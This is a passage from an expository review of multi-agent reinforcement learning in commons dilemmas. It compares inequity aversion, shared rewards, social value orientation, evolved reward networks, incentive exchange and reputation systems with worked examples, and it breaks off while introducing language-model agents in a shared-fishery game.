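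PPO agents that started in a group of five nonetheless ate red mushrooms almost exclusively and earned little. The benefit of eating a green one came many steps later, through what other players did. Agents that started alone and gained companions one at a time learned to eat green mushrooms, because a lone player keeps the full reward of 2 and the advantage is clear from the start. This gradual introduction corrected the selfish agents' mistake here, but it did not prevent the collapse in Commons Harvest.

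Better credit assignment should therefore help more in Externality Mushrooms than in Commons Harvest with seven self-interested agents. The method in *Beyond Temporal Proximity* moves reward back to the earlier actions that seem to have produced it, without changing the total reward. In Externality Mushrooms, this could help an agent learn that green mushrooms are worth eating. In Commons Harvest, it would make the later loss easier to detect, but each agent's reward would still include only its own share of that loss.

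## Inequity aversion as an early signal of later harm

An agent that over-picks a shared orchard bears only a small part of the harm, and bears it late. Hughes and colleagues tried to ease both problems with an intrinsic reward, which the agent's own program adds to the reward from the game. Their agents lose reward whenever their recent earnings differ from those of the other players. A gap in earnings usually opens as soon as somebody starts taking more than the rest, well before the apples run out, so the agents get what the researchers call an "early warning system".

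### The Fehr–Schmidt utility

The idea comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who in 1999 proposed a formula for people who care about their own payoff but dislike inequality. With N players who receive payoffs r₁ to r_N, the utility of player i is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) × Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) × Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Both sums run over all the other players. The sum after α adds up how far others are ahead of player i, so α measures aversion to disadvantageous inequity, or envy. The sum after β adds up how far player i is ahead of others, so β measures aversion to advantageous inequity, or guilt.

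Suppose Ann earns 10, Ben 6 and Cal 2, and all three have α = 0.5 and β = 0.25.

| Player | Payoff | Total behind others | Total ahead of others | Envy | Guilt | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Ben | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Cal | 2 | 12 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −1 |

Ann is 4 ahead of Ben and 8 ahead of Cal, which lowers her utility by 0.25/2 × 12 = 1.5. If she gave 1 to Cal, her lead over Ben would shrink by 1 and her lead over Cal by 2, reducing her guilt by 0.375. That is less than the 1 she would give up, so she keeps it. She would give only if β were above 2/3. Cal would give up 1 to make Ann lose 8, leaving Cal with 1, Ann with 2 and Ben with 6. Cal's utility would rise from −1 to −0.5 despite the smaller payoff.

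Fehr and Schmidt argued that most people mind being behind more than being ahead, so that α is larger than β. Hughes and colleagues describe the evidence for this as mixed.

### Comparing earnings over time

In a one-shot game all the payoffs arrive together. In Harvest, players pick apples at different steps, so a comparison of rewards step by step would make whoever has just picked an apple look rich and everyone else poor. Hughes and colleagues therefore give each player j a trace, a running total of its rewards that gradually fades:

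eⱼ(t) = γλ × eⱼ(t−1) + rⱼ(t)

Here γ is the discount factor and λ is another number between 0 and 1. The closer γλ is to 1, the longer past apples count. Agent i then learns from the reward

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(N−1) × Σⱼ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(N−1) × Σⱼ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

The original paper has a misprint in the last term, where the agent's own trace carries the other player's label. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) prints the term correctly.

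Now let Ann, Ben and Cal pick apples for four steps, with the same α and β as before and γλ = 0.9. Ann picks at steps 1 to 3, Ben at step 2 and Cal at step 4.

| Step | Ann's trace | Ben's trace | Cal's trace | Ann's reward | Ben's reward | Cal's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 | −0.73 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.44 | −0.57 | −0.90 |
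| 4 | 2.44 | 0.81 | 1 | −0.38 | −0.45 | 0.62 |

At step 3, Ann's trace is 0.9 × 1.9 + 1 = 2.71. She is 1.81 ahead of Ben and 2.71 ahead of Cal, so guilt reduces her reward for the third apple by 0.125 × 4.52 = 0.565, to about 0.44. At step 4 she picks nothing and still loses 0.38, because her trace has hardly faded. Her total reward over the four steps is 1.45 for three apples.

Depletion affects inequity aversion only to the extent that some players cause more of it than others and earn more by doing so. If all three players had picked an apple at every step, their traces would have stayed equal and each would have received the full reward of 1, even if together they had stripped the orchard.

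The method also requires every agent to see all the other agents' reward traces at every step. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that agents cannot train independently if they have to see each other's rewards.

### What guilt and envy do to the short-term payoffs

Over a few steps, a player who over-picks earns more than one who holds back, whatever the others do. Hughes and colleagues argue that inequity aversion can remove this short-term advantage, either through guilt or through envy and fines.

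Guilt directly reduces an over-picker's advantage. In a group of five where m of the other players hold back, an over-picker is g ahead of each of those m, so guilt shrinks its advantage from g to g(1 − βm/4). The reduction is largest when all four others hold back. A lone guilty agent among over-pickers is ahead of nobody, so guilt gives it no reason to change. This helps explain why guilt works only when much of the group feels it.

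By this formula, guilt alone makes restraint the better choice only if β is above 1. A player with such a high weight would rather throw a point away than keep it when ahead of everyone. Yet Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with β = 0.05. The traces can explain much of the discrepancy. An agent that stays ahead of everyone is penalized for an extra apple at every step while the apple's trace fades, and the discounted penalties add up to β/(1 − γ²λ). With γ = 0.99, even β = 0.05 makes this total exceed the apple's value of 1 once λ is above about 0.97.

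Envy alone strengthens the incentive to over-pick, because a player who holds back while others over-pick falls behind and can catch up by over-picking too. If one of the other four players over-picks and α = 5, the value that worked best for Hughes and colleagues, the advantage of over-picking rises from g to 2.25g.

Envy is useful because an agent can also close the gap with a fine, which takes 1 from the agent and 50 from the target. Suppose an over-picker has a trace of 10 and the other four players, one of them envious, have traces of 0. The envious agent loses 5/4 × 10 = 12.5 to envy at every step. If it fines the over-picker, it loses 1 for the fine and its own trace falls to −1, slightly behind the three bystanders, so it loses another 3.75 to envy. Its total loss at that step is 4.75 instead of 12.5. The over-picker's trace is now −40 and will take a long time to recover, so the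 reduction in envy lasts.

A fine of 50 is also large compared with the gain from over-picking. If over-picking brings one extra apple every four steps, the gain is cancelled once over-pickers are fined one more time every 200 steps than restrained players.

This part of the argument assumes that fines fall mainly on defectors, but the formula doesn't guarantee that. An envious agent benefits from fining whoever is ahead, so a player who happens to stand beside a dense patch and picks from it without harming it is as good a target as one who strips a sparse patch. Over-pickers are likely to be ahead when they over-pick, so the assumption is reasonable in Harvest, but only as long as earnings are a fair guide to behaviour.

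Fines can also lead to more fines. In the example, the over-picker ends up 40 behind each of the three bystanders and 39 behind the agent that fined it. If the over-picker is also envious, with α = 5, it loses about 199 at every step and can reduce that loss by fining the others.

### Results in Harvest and Cleanup

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with A3C, a method in which each agent learns a policy and an estimate of its future reward. Twenty-four copies of each agent played in separate games at the same time. The researchers tested guilt and envy separately and varied how many of the five agents had each preference.

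In Harvest, giving all five agents guilt only slightly improved collective return, apples eaten and sustainability compared with selfish groups. Envy improved them much more, even when only one of the five agents had it. That agent fined the over-pickers, and the group's harvest became sustainable.

An earlier version of the paper, *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), suggests why guilt does so little in Harvest. An agent's advantage from picking depends on the apples' exact positions, which change quickly, so guilt is a noisy guide to which apples to spare. A fine, by contrast, penalizes the over-picker at the right time and place.

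The same version calls the resulting cooperation "grossly inefficient", because the group loses a huge amount of reward to fines. Each fine must save more than 51 apples, directly or by deterrence, to make up for the reward it destroys. The researchers compare this to laboratory experiments in which people spend heavily on punishing free-riders.

Guilt, but not envy, led agents to cooperate in Cleanup. In a group of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned a large collective return without relying on fines. Unlike in Harvest, a guilty agent in Cleanup has an obvious way to reduce its guilt, because cleaning makes apples grow for the others to eat, which narrows its lead. An envious agent can fine a free-rider, which makes free-riding less attractive but gives nobody a direct reason to clean.

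But guilty agents are easy to exploit. They lose reward for being ahead of others but not for being behind, so when a selfish player stays in the orchard and eats the apples that grow because the guilty agents clean, their intrinsic reward gives them no reason to resist. A selfish agent would therefore tend to do well in a group of guilty agents, and if players could choose their preferences, guilt might not last.

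The paper by Hughes and colleagues shows most of its results as curves, but Jaques and colleagues list the final collective returns it reported for inequity-averse agents alongside those of a selfish A3C baseline.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity-averse | 275 | 750 |

The return roughly tripled in Cleanup and rose by 55 per cent in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues report that both studies dropped Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, so the Harvest scores cover only groups in which every agent did. An idle agent leaves more apples for the rest and makes a sustainable harvest much easier, so including those runs would have inflated the scores.

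The weights are a further reason for caution. Hughes and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the ones that gave the strongest results, with α a hundred times as large as β. Their results show that inequity aversion can produce cooperation in these games, but not that it would do so at the levels of envy and guilt found in people.

The researchers checked whether their agents behaved like people with such preferences in simpler situations. They put two agents in separate rooms, where each could affect the other only by pressing a button. In one game, all the apples began in one agent's room, and pressing its button sent any uneaten apples to the other agent. Selfish agents never learned to press it, while guilty agents pressed it significantly more often, although this could only reduce their own harvest. The game imitates the dictator game, in which people mostly give away between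 10 and 50 per cent of a sum of money they could keep.

In another game, one agent started with twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer agent could press a button that destroyed whatever the richer one had left. Envious agents pressed it, though they gained no apples. The richer agent had harmed nobody, and in that respect the result supports the worry about who gets fined. The preference that leads agents to fine over-pickers in Harvest also makes them willing to destroy the apples of a player who was only lucky.

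### Delaying the signal

These results could come from changed incentives alone, since an agent that dislikes being ahead gains less from over-picking. *Inequity aversion improves credit assignment in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) claims that inequity aversion also gives agents an immediate signal to learn from, whereas free-riding harms the group only after a long lag.

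Hughes and colleagues tested whether timing mattered by keeping the preferences the same but delaying the intrinsic reward. In Cleanup, delayed guilt no longer improved the collective return. In Harvest, delayed envy no longer led to effective policing, and the gain in apples eaten disappeared.

The test suggests that inequity aversion is not enough by itself. The delayed agents had the same formula and weights for disliking inequality, but this did not help them. Inequity aversion helps these learners only if the penalty comes soon after the actions that caused it.

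The result from delaying the penalty is weaker evidence about why selfish agents fail. Almost any reward is harder to learn from when it comes late, so the result might reflect the limits of A3C more than the nature of social dilemmas. The agent also discounts a delayed penalty, which shrinks it. It may also associate the penalty with the wrong action. An agent that gets ahead by eating apples and then leaves to clean the river may receive the guilt penalty while it is cleaning, and so learn to avoid cleaning. Enlarging the delayed penalty to offset the discounting would show how much of the effect is due to discounting.

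In Harvest, the delay mainly affects the agent that fines others. It has to learn that firing the beam at a player who is ahead brings relief, which is hard if the relief comes much later. Over-pickers then go unfined, whether or not they could have learned from the loss of apples itself.

The results in the previous section also count against credit assignment as the main obstacle in the commons game. Seven agents that each received the group's total reward learned to leave apples unpicked without any early signal. A more direct test would penalize a selfish agent, when it picks an apple, for its own share of the apples that will not grow as a result. This would make the agent's natural loss immediate without changing its objective. If the agent then picked less, credit assignment would have been the problem, whereas if it kept picking, the problem would be that most of the loss falls on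 others.

### When earnings are a poor guide

Later studies have had mixed results with inequity aversion, and several of the failures occur where a player's earnings are weak evidence of how it has behaved.

In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of agents in Harvest. Inequity-averse pairs collected a combined 0.43 apples per step and selfish pairs 0.49, but the comparison rests on one random seed, so the difference means little. Both kinds left the orchard almost bare. Inequity aversion had very little to correct, because the selfish pairs were already sharing the apples almost equally as they stripped the orchard, scoring 0.99 out of 1 on equality.

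In a harder version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half the time, inequity-averse pairs averaged 0.14 apples per step and selfish pairs averaged 0.12. The inequity-averse pairs' results varied widely over ten runs, and both agents cleaned regularly in only two of them. Wei and colleagues found that these pairs became more equal mainly because the free-rider left some apples to its partner, and much less because it cleaned more. Leaving apples reduces guilt as well as cleaning does, but it doesn't increase the supply of apples.

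Earnings can also differ for reasons unrelated to cooperation. Demir and colleagues trained ten agents in a Harvest game where five received 1.5 for each apple and the other five received 0.5. With inequity aversion, the low earners stopped moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples. The researchers attribute this to the heavy penalty for falling behind. A low earner that picks an apple still narrows the gap a little, so the formula doesn't directly reward standing still. But the agent received a large penalty at nearly every step whatever it did, which probably obscured the small gain from picking.

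*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) reports a similar weakness in a Harvest game with four agents, where two started close to the apples and two far away. Inequity-averse agents learned only a little and performed poorly.

Demir and colleagues rescale each agent's trace so that 0 is the lowest value it has reached so far and 1 the highest, and then compare the rescaled traces. They also let the designer give more influential agents a stronger social preference. Instead of having full access to everyone's earnings, agents use estimates that they update when they see each other and pass on to those they meet. Agents with all these changes earned more in the unequal Harvest game than ordinary inequity-averse agents, and both groups took an active part in the harvest.

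Rescaling removes differences due to unequal rewards, but it may also remove some that are due to greed. If a player steadily takes three apples for every one its neighbour takes, both will be close to their own maximums. The formula then counts them as equal, and the over-picker feels no guilt.

In Cleanup, the trace is misleading for the players who contribute most. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, point out that a cleaner's trace stays low while it works, even though the work will soon bring it apples. An agent that has just eaten therefore seems much better off than it is. When they gave agents a strong guilt weight, the agents stopped eating and the groups harvested nothing. With a weaker weight, five inequity-averse agents trained with PPO earned 964 between them, against 248 for selfish agents, which supports the original result with a different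 learning method. Seven agents earned only 345, with large differences between runs.

To correct the misjudgement, Mohamed and colleagues added a forecast to each trace. The agent uses its own estimate of future reward to judge what it would expect to earn in the other player's position. They also removed the need to see other agents' rewards. Each agent learns from its own experience which events bring reward and applies this to what it sees the others do. With both changes, five agents in Cleanup earned 1,353 and shared the cleaning almost equally, and the poorest earned 252 instead of 96.

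This version still needs a lot of information, because each agent receives the observations and actions of all the others during training. It also depended on a view of the whole map. When agents without memory could see only the area around them, the groups with the forecast earned nothing in Cleanup. The estimated rewards were still accurate, but the forecasts were not, because each agent had to judge positions in parts of the map it could not see. Adding the forecast to agents that knew everyone's true rewards also ruined their harvest.

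The same study gives the strongest reason to doubt that envy reliably protects a commons. In Commons Harvest with seven agents and fines of the usual size, selfish groups earned 211. Groups of inequity-averse agents with access to the true rewards averaged −1,935, which is possible only because they fined one another. The 95 per cent interval extends more than 4,500 either side of that average, so a few very bad runs probably account for most of the loss. But these groups also did little to preserve the orchard, eating their apples at step 88 of 1,000 on average, compared with step 46 for the selfish groups.

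Agents with estimated rewards and the forecast avoided these fights, after tuning selected weaker envy. They earned 271, modestly more than the selfish groups, and also ate most of their apples early.

Hughes and colleagues had found that one envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable. Mohamed and colleagues used a different learning method, larger groups and a different map, and they made every agent averse to inequality. That last difference may matter most, because envy gives a fined player a reason to strike back that a selfish player doesn't have. Training one envious agent with six selfish ones on Mohamed and colleagues' map would show whether envy fails there in general or only when every agent has it.

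## Other remedies: shared rewards, incentives and reputation

Inequity-averse agents react to a gap in earnings, which is only an indirect sign of damage to the orchard. If each agent instead valued the apples that others pick, the damage itself would lower its reward. Several methods change agents' rewards in this way, while others make an agent's reward depend on how its neighbours respond to it.

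### Common reward and lazy agents

The simplest change is to give all agents a common reward, so that an agent that strips a patch bears the group's whole loss. The loss still comes late, but this change alone raised returns about fivefold or more on the Commons Harvest maps.

With a common reward, an agent also receives reward for apples it had no part in. This makes it harder to learn which actions lead to reward. It also lets an agent benefit from the others' work without contributing, which Guo and colleagues call the lazy-agent problem.

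Laziness may do little harm in Harvest, because an idle agent lets apples grow, but in Cleanup somebody has to leave the orchard to clean. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents on their average reward in the version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam fails half the time. In all ten runs, one agent did the cleaning while the other only picked apples. Selfish pairs split the work the same way, so the shared reward neither caused nor prevented the split.

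*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* objects that an agent that cleans all the time for the collective good never gets any apples. This matters a great deal if the agents represent five fishing crews, though little if they are all robots with one owner.

One remedy gives more weight to agents that earn little. In *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) replace the plain sum of returns with an objective that depends on a number α. At α = 0, the objective is the plain sum. At α = 1, it is the sum of the logarithms of the returns, so doubling a poor agent's return counts as much as doubling a rich one's. When α is very large, only the worst-off agent matters. In Cleanup and Common Harvest, Xu and colleagues report fairer outcomes and higher total returns than the same learning method achieved with the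 plain sum.

### Exchanging part of each reward

Agents can also share only part of what they earn. Under reward exchange, which Willis and colleagues proposed and Guo and colleagues tested, each of n agents keeps a fraction s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent i then learns from

Uᵢ = s × rᵢ + (1−s)/(n−1) × (sum of the other agents' rewards)

Agents are selfish when s = 1, but when s = 1/n, an agent values an apple equally no matter who picks it, as it would under a common reward.

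Five players share the two-by-two patch from earlier, which has three apples standing. If all five hold back, each earns 0.01 apples a step, and the exchange changes nothing because everyone gives and receives the same amount. If one player strips the patch, it keeps a fraction s of the three apples, or 3s. At γ = 0.99, waiting is worth 0.99 apples, so holding back is better once s falls below 0.33. At that threshold, another player's apple counts for about half as much as one's own.

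At γ = 0.9, waiting is worth only 0.09, while stripping the patch is worth at least 0.6 however much the players share. Reward exchange changes who bears the loss, but it can't make an impatient agent care about later losses. It also doesn't remove distrust. At γ = 0.99 and s = 0.33, a player who expects the others to strip the patch gets 0.6 by joining them and about 0.5 by not joining.

Guo and colleagues varied how much agents valued each other's apples relative to their own, from 0 (selfish) to 1 (common reward), and measured the returns.

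| Map | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Partnership | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |

A weight of 0.25 more than doubled the return on the closed map but had almost no effect on the open one. Walls already make an agent bear more of the damage it does, so the exchange has less to correct. Guo and colleagues conclude that the open map needs a full common reward, because 0.75 fell just short of their cut-off of 95 per cent of the best return. But the results at 0.75 and 1 vary enough between runs to overlap, so the sharp rise between 0.25 and 0.5 is the more reliable finding.

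In Cleanup, a weight of 0.5 gave the best return, about 1,780 compared with 970 for a common reward. This fits the idea that agents learn more easily which actions are rewarded when they keep some of their own reward.

Someone has to set s and hold every agent to it. In the patch, a player who keeps all its apples while the other four share theirs is again tempted by the full three apples. The Schelling diagrams showed that on the open map, a single selfishly trained agent was enough to ruin the others' returns.

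### A preferred split

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how a person likes rewards to be divided between themselves and others. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* expresses it as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

An agent that earns 4 while the others average 2 observes an angle of about 27°. Equal earnings give 45°, and an agent that earns nothing while others earn something observes 90°. Each agent has a target angle, and it learns from

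U = r − w × |target − θ|

where w sets how much the target matters. The rewards in the angle are running averages, as with inequity aversion, so the signal comes well before the orchard runs out.

The angle depends only on how rewards are divided, not on their size. One apple each and a hundred apples each both give 45°. An agent with a target of 45° therefore incurs no penalty when the whole group strips the orchard at the same speed. An agent with a target of 90° is penalized whenever it earns anything.

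This probably explains why moderate targets helped so little. In HarvestPatch, uniform groups with a target of 45° collected only slightly more than those with 0° (666 against 588), and those with 90° did far better. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern on the open map with a different learning method: 80 at 0°, 68 at 45°, 238 at 67.5° and 255 at 90°. Both studies chose w by testing agents with a target of 90°, which may have put agents with other targets at a disadvantage.

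The pure altruists' very unequal earnings were a form of the lazy-agent problem. The researchers also trained 80 mixed populations of 30 agents, drawing each agent's target from a bell curve around a mean between 15° and 75°. Five agents at a time played together. Populations with a mean of 75° collected 1,168, less than the pure altruists' 1,553, but scored 0.76 on equality instead of 0.29. The median return averaged 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. (These medians are far too low to be on the same scale as the totals, so only the ratio between them means much.)

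The mixed populations' advantage may not come from diversity itself, because the two sets of populations also had different average targets, and a third of the uniform ones were pure altruists with very unequal earnings. At 45°, the only average target found in both sets, mixed populations collected 764 and uniform ones 666. That gap is much smaller than the variation among the mixed populations.

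The evidence for real restraint is better. In one mixed population with a mean target of 75°, agents with higher targets more often spared the last apple in a patch. They also kept further away from other agents, so fewer of them picked from the same patch at once. Neither behaviour protects them from a newcomer that pursues only apples. Psychologists noted in the 1970s that in two-player games, if one player acts to benefit the other, the other often does best by pursuing its own reward.

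### Caring about the total as well

A preference can reward equality without being satisfied by equal poverty. Wei and colleagues combine altruism and fairness in one formula, which for two agents is

u = (α × own^ρ + (1−α) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

α is the weight on the agent's own return. With ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum, and lower values of ρ penalize unequal returns more heavily. The paper's text says that agents ignore inequality at ρ = 0, but the formula gives that result at ρ = 1. In Harvest, Wei and colleagues used α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.6, so each agent put more than twice as much weight on its partner's return as on its own.

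If both agents earn 5, the formula gives 5. If the agent earns 8 and its partner 2, the formula gives about 3.5, while a plain weighted sum would give 3.8. Doubling both returns doubles the result, so two agents that share a bare orchard equally still get a low result.

The formula uses future returns rather than recent earnings. It makes an agent bear its partner's losses but does not make those losses arrive sooner, so the agent still has to learn that picking apples now means fewer will appear much later.

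In Harvest, pairs with this preference gathered apples at an almost constant rate throughout the episode. They collected 0.72 apples per step, compared with 0.58 for pairs trained on their average reward and 0.49 for selfish pairs. The beam in this version fines agents instead of removing them, so the steady harvest came from how the agents picked. These results come from a single random seed and cover only pairs.

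Altruism accounted for most of the effect. Lowering α eliminated the late decline in harvests. Varying ρ from 1 to −1 in groups of five changed little, and even ρ = −10 only partly prevented the decline. As with inequity aversion, the effect was small because there was little inequality to correct.

Free-riders can exploit this method. Wei and colleagues report that their agents tend not to punish free-riders, and an agent that values a partner's apples more than twice as much as its own would have little reason to do so.

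### Letting evolution choose

In all these methods, a designer picks the preference and then tunes its weights. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) instead let a process like natural selection find the preference. A very small neural network, called the reward network, takes in the recent rewards of all five players and produces an intrinsic reward. Each agent learns to maximise this reward plus its own apples. Periodically, the program replaces the less successful reward networks with copies of the more successful ones, with small random changes.

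Learning and evolution work on very different timescales. An agent learns step by step with γ = 0.99, so it gives almost no weight to a loss 500 steps away. Evolution selects reward networks by their undiscounted returns over whole episodes of 1,000 steps, averaged over roughly a thousand episodes, so an apple at step 900 counts as much as one at step 1. A reward network that immediately penalizes an agent for stripping a patch can therefore spread because of benefits that arrive too late for the agent to weigh properly. Wang and colleagues argue that evolution in this way turns a delayed consequence into an immediate signal.

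Selecting reward networks by long-term return was not enough on its own. When each agent had its own reward network, judged by that agent's own return, and met random partners, groups did no better in Cleanup than agents with no reward network and only moderately better in Harvest. Selection took later losses into account, but other agents bore most of the losses that an agent's defection caused.

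Cooperation emerged when all five players in an episode shared one reward network and evolution scored it by the group's total return, although the agents' policies still competed on individual returns. These groups did about as well as those with hand-designed inequity aversion, even with random partners. This comparison is some of the clearest evidence that lateness and dilution are separate problems. Both arrangements had the slower timescale, but only the shared one gave a selfish reward network a lower score for the harm it caused.

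A third arrangement kept individual reward networks but grouped agents with others of similar recent cooperativeness. This also worked, but it needs an accurate measure of cooperation. In Harvest, the researchers counted an agent as cooperative if it had earned less than its group's average. An agent that was bad at picking would also meet that criterion.

The preferences that evolved differed between the games. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding. The Harvest network was more complex, with two large weights of opposite sign, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a way of also discouraging over-picking by others. In Harvest, agents with the shared network based on past rewards fined each other less than agents with individual networks did, and they picked much later in the episode than agents with no reward network. As in Wei and colleagues' version, fines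 do not remove agents from the game, so the gain cannot be explained by fewer agents harvesting.

With evolution, the designer does not have to choose the weights but must still decide whose success counts. It also matters that no agent could swap the shared reward network for a more selfish one. The poor results with individual networks suggest that agents would do badly if they could.

### Incentives between neighbours

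Altmann and colleagues propose a method called DRIVE, in which agents adjust each other's rewards as they play. One exchange works as follows:

1. After each step, an agent checks whether things went at least as well as it expected, by comparing its reward plus the discounted value of its new situation with the value of its old one.
2. If they did, it reports its reward to every agent in view.
3. Each recipient replies with its own average reward so far minus the reported reward.
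4. The sender adds the lowest reply to its reward. Each recipient subtracts from its own reward the lowest difference it sent out.

Suppose Ann picks an apple in view of Ben, whose reward has averaged 0.2 a step, and Cal, whose reward has averaged 0.1. Ben and Cal pick nothing and send no reports. Their replies are −0.8 and −0.9, so Ann's reward falls from 1 to 0.1. Ben's rises from 0 to 0.8 and Cal's from 0 to 0.9. The agents don't exchange any apples, and the adjusted rewards add up to more than the one apple Ann picked, because each agent's program changes the reward it learns from.

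Ann ends up with exactly Cal's average, whatever she earned, because the reply replaces her own reward with the worst-off neighbour's average. Racing for apples in front of poorer neighbours therefore brings no immediate advantage. The correction arrives in the same step as the apple, but it is no larger for the last apple in a patch than for one from a dense cluster. An apple picked out of the neighbours' sight is still worth 1.

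Altmann and colleagues prove that, in the prisoner's dilemma, the exchange swaps the payoffs of a defector and its victim. With the payoffs used earlier, a defector would get 0 instead of 4 and its victim 4 instead of 0, so cooperating would always be better. The proof assumes that the victim's average has fallen to 0. After long cooperation the victim's average is 3, and a first defection would earn the defector 3, the same as cooperating. In that case DRIVE removes the temptation to defect without punishing the defector, and the penalty builds up only if the exploitation continues.

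The researchers tested twelve agents in Harvest over 20 training runs, with sustainability as the main measure. DRIVE and MATE, an earlier method in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value, did best, with MATE slightly ahead. DRIVE had the advantage when the researchers changed the size of all rewards during training. A token worth 1 has little effect if an apple is worth 10, whereas DRIVE's incentives grow with the value of the apples. DRIVE kept performing well under all four patterns of change, apart from brief dips when rewards shrank almost to nothing. MATE did so under only one, a steady increase.

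It is less clear how much of the gain in Harvest came from restraint. Agents in this version can use the time-out beam, and DRIVE groups spent more time in time-out than MATE groups under three of the four patterns. Training DRIVE agents without the beam, as Perolat and colleagues did with selfish agents, would show how much of the harvest depends on using it to keep rivals out.

The exchange also relies on agents to report their own gains. A defector that never reports keeps its full reward and can still collect the increases from other agents' reports. In Altmann and colleagues' two-player analysis, the silent defector receives the temptation payoff, although they argue that withholding reports brings no stable advantage. They acknowledge that no scheme based on self-reported signals can punish an agent that defects and stays silent. False replies are also a risk, because a single very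 low reply can impose a large penalty on an honest agent.

### Reputation and gossip

In *Gossip Agents*, other agents do the reporting. Wu and Silva gave ten DQN agents opinions of one another, on a scale from −1 to 1, and fixed rules for updating them in Harvest:

- An agent loses standing if an observer sees it eat one of the last two apples in view, and gains standing if it is next to such an apple and leaves it.
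- If an observer sees no apples at all, every agent in view loses standing.
- An agent loses standing for firing the time-out beam at someone with a good reputation, but not for firing it at someone with a bad one.

Each agent then averages its opinions with those of agents within a certain distance. The researchers set that distance to zero, five squares or the whole map. An agent's reputation is the population's average opinion of it, smoothed over time, and the program adds this reputation to the agent's reward at every step. Each agent also sees others in yellow if its opinion of them is good and in red if it is bad.

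By the end of training, agents in groups with reputation collected more than 110 apples each, however far gossip spread, compared with about 50 each in groups without it. The average time of picking fell from about step 480 to 260 without reputation, but stayed substantially later with it. Groups with reputation also had fewer agents in time-out, so they harvested more with more agents active. In the original commons game, by contrast, the harvest recovered when agents were excluded.

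The agents do show restraint, but they did not have to discover it themselves, because the rules directly reward them for leaving scarce apples alone. Almost all of the delayed loss from picking those apples therefore becomes immediate. A perfect reputation earns a reward of 1 at every step, the same as an apple, so it can earn up to 1,000 over an episode in which agents pick little more than 110 apples. The rules also depend on a designer who already knows how apples regrow.

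Gossip added much less than the reputation reward. Agents that shared no opinions still harvested more than twice as much as those without reputation, though their picking times varied widely between runs. Sharing opinions across the whole map gave the highest harvest and directed time-outs most accurately at agents with bad reputations. It also made earnings less equal, perhaps because an agent with a bad reputation could not escape it by moving and spent too long in time-out to repair it. Sharing opinions only within five squares kept most of the benefit without the added inequality.

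Among people, a bad reputation hurts mainly because others stop cooperating with its owner, but here the program subtracts it from the agent's reward, so it hurts even if nobody reacts. Removing that penalty while keeping the yellow and red colours would show whether the neighbours' behaviour is enough to protect the orchard. It would also better show what happens when a newcomer cares only about apples, since only the beam could then restrain it. Wu and Silva also assume that agents pass on their opinions truthfully, although an agent could gain by spreading false criticism of a rival.

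In laboratory experiments, people sharing a commons cooperate more readily when they can communicate, as Wang and colleagues note, citing work that includes the experiments Marco Janssen, Elinor Ostrom and others published in *Science* in 2010. Wu and Silva report that cooperation in human groups also lasts better when people can change whom they interact with. By talking, a group can agree on a rule before anyone has broken it, such as who harvests where or how many apples to leave. The agents in DRIVE and *Gossip Agents* can only react to what has already happened, with a number whose meaning their designers fixed in advance.

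## Language-model agents sharing a resource that regrows

A language model can play these games without being trained on them. At each turn, a program sends the model a written description of the situation, and the model replies with an action. The description can include rules that reinforcement learners had to discover over thousands of episodes, such as the rule that a bare patch stays bare. It can also include notes the model wrote earlier, so an agent's behaviour can change from one episode to the next without any change to its network.

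An agent that is told the regrowth rule no longer needs long trial and error to connect picking an apple with a later shortage. But its reasons for taking too much are harder to identify, because most of these experiments have no set discount factor. The agent may be impatient, may fail to work out what the rule implies, or may expect the others to take whatever it leaves. If its instructions tell it to pursue only its own score, it can also have good reason to overuse the resource when others bear most of the damage.

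### A lake that doubles every month

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested groups of five language-model agents on a platform called GovSim. In one scenario, the agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses permanently. Two other scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic. Each game runs for up to twelve months.

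Five agents can each take 10 tons every month, because the 50 tons they leave grow back to 100. Each then finishes the year with 120 tons. An agent that took everything the others left in the first month would finish with only 60, so an agent that trusts the others and values all months equally does better by taking 10 tons a month.

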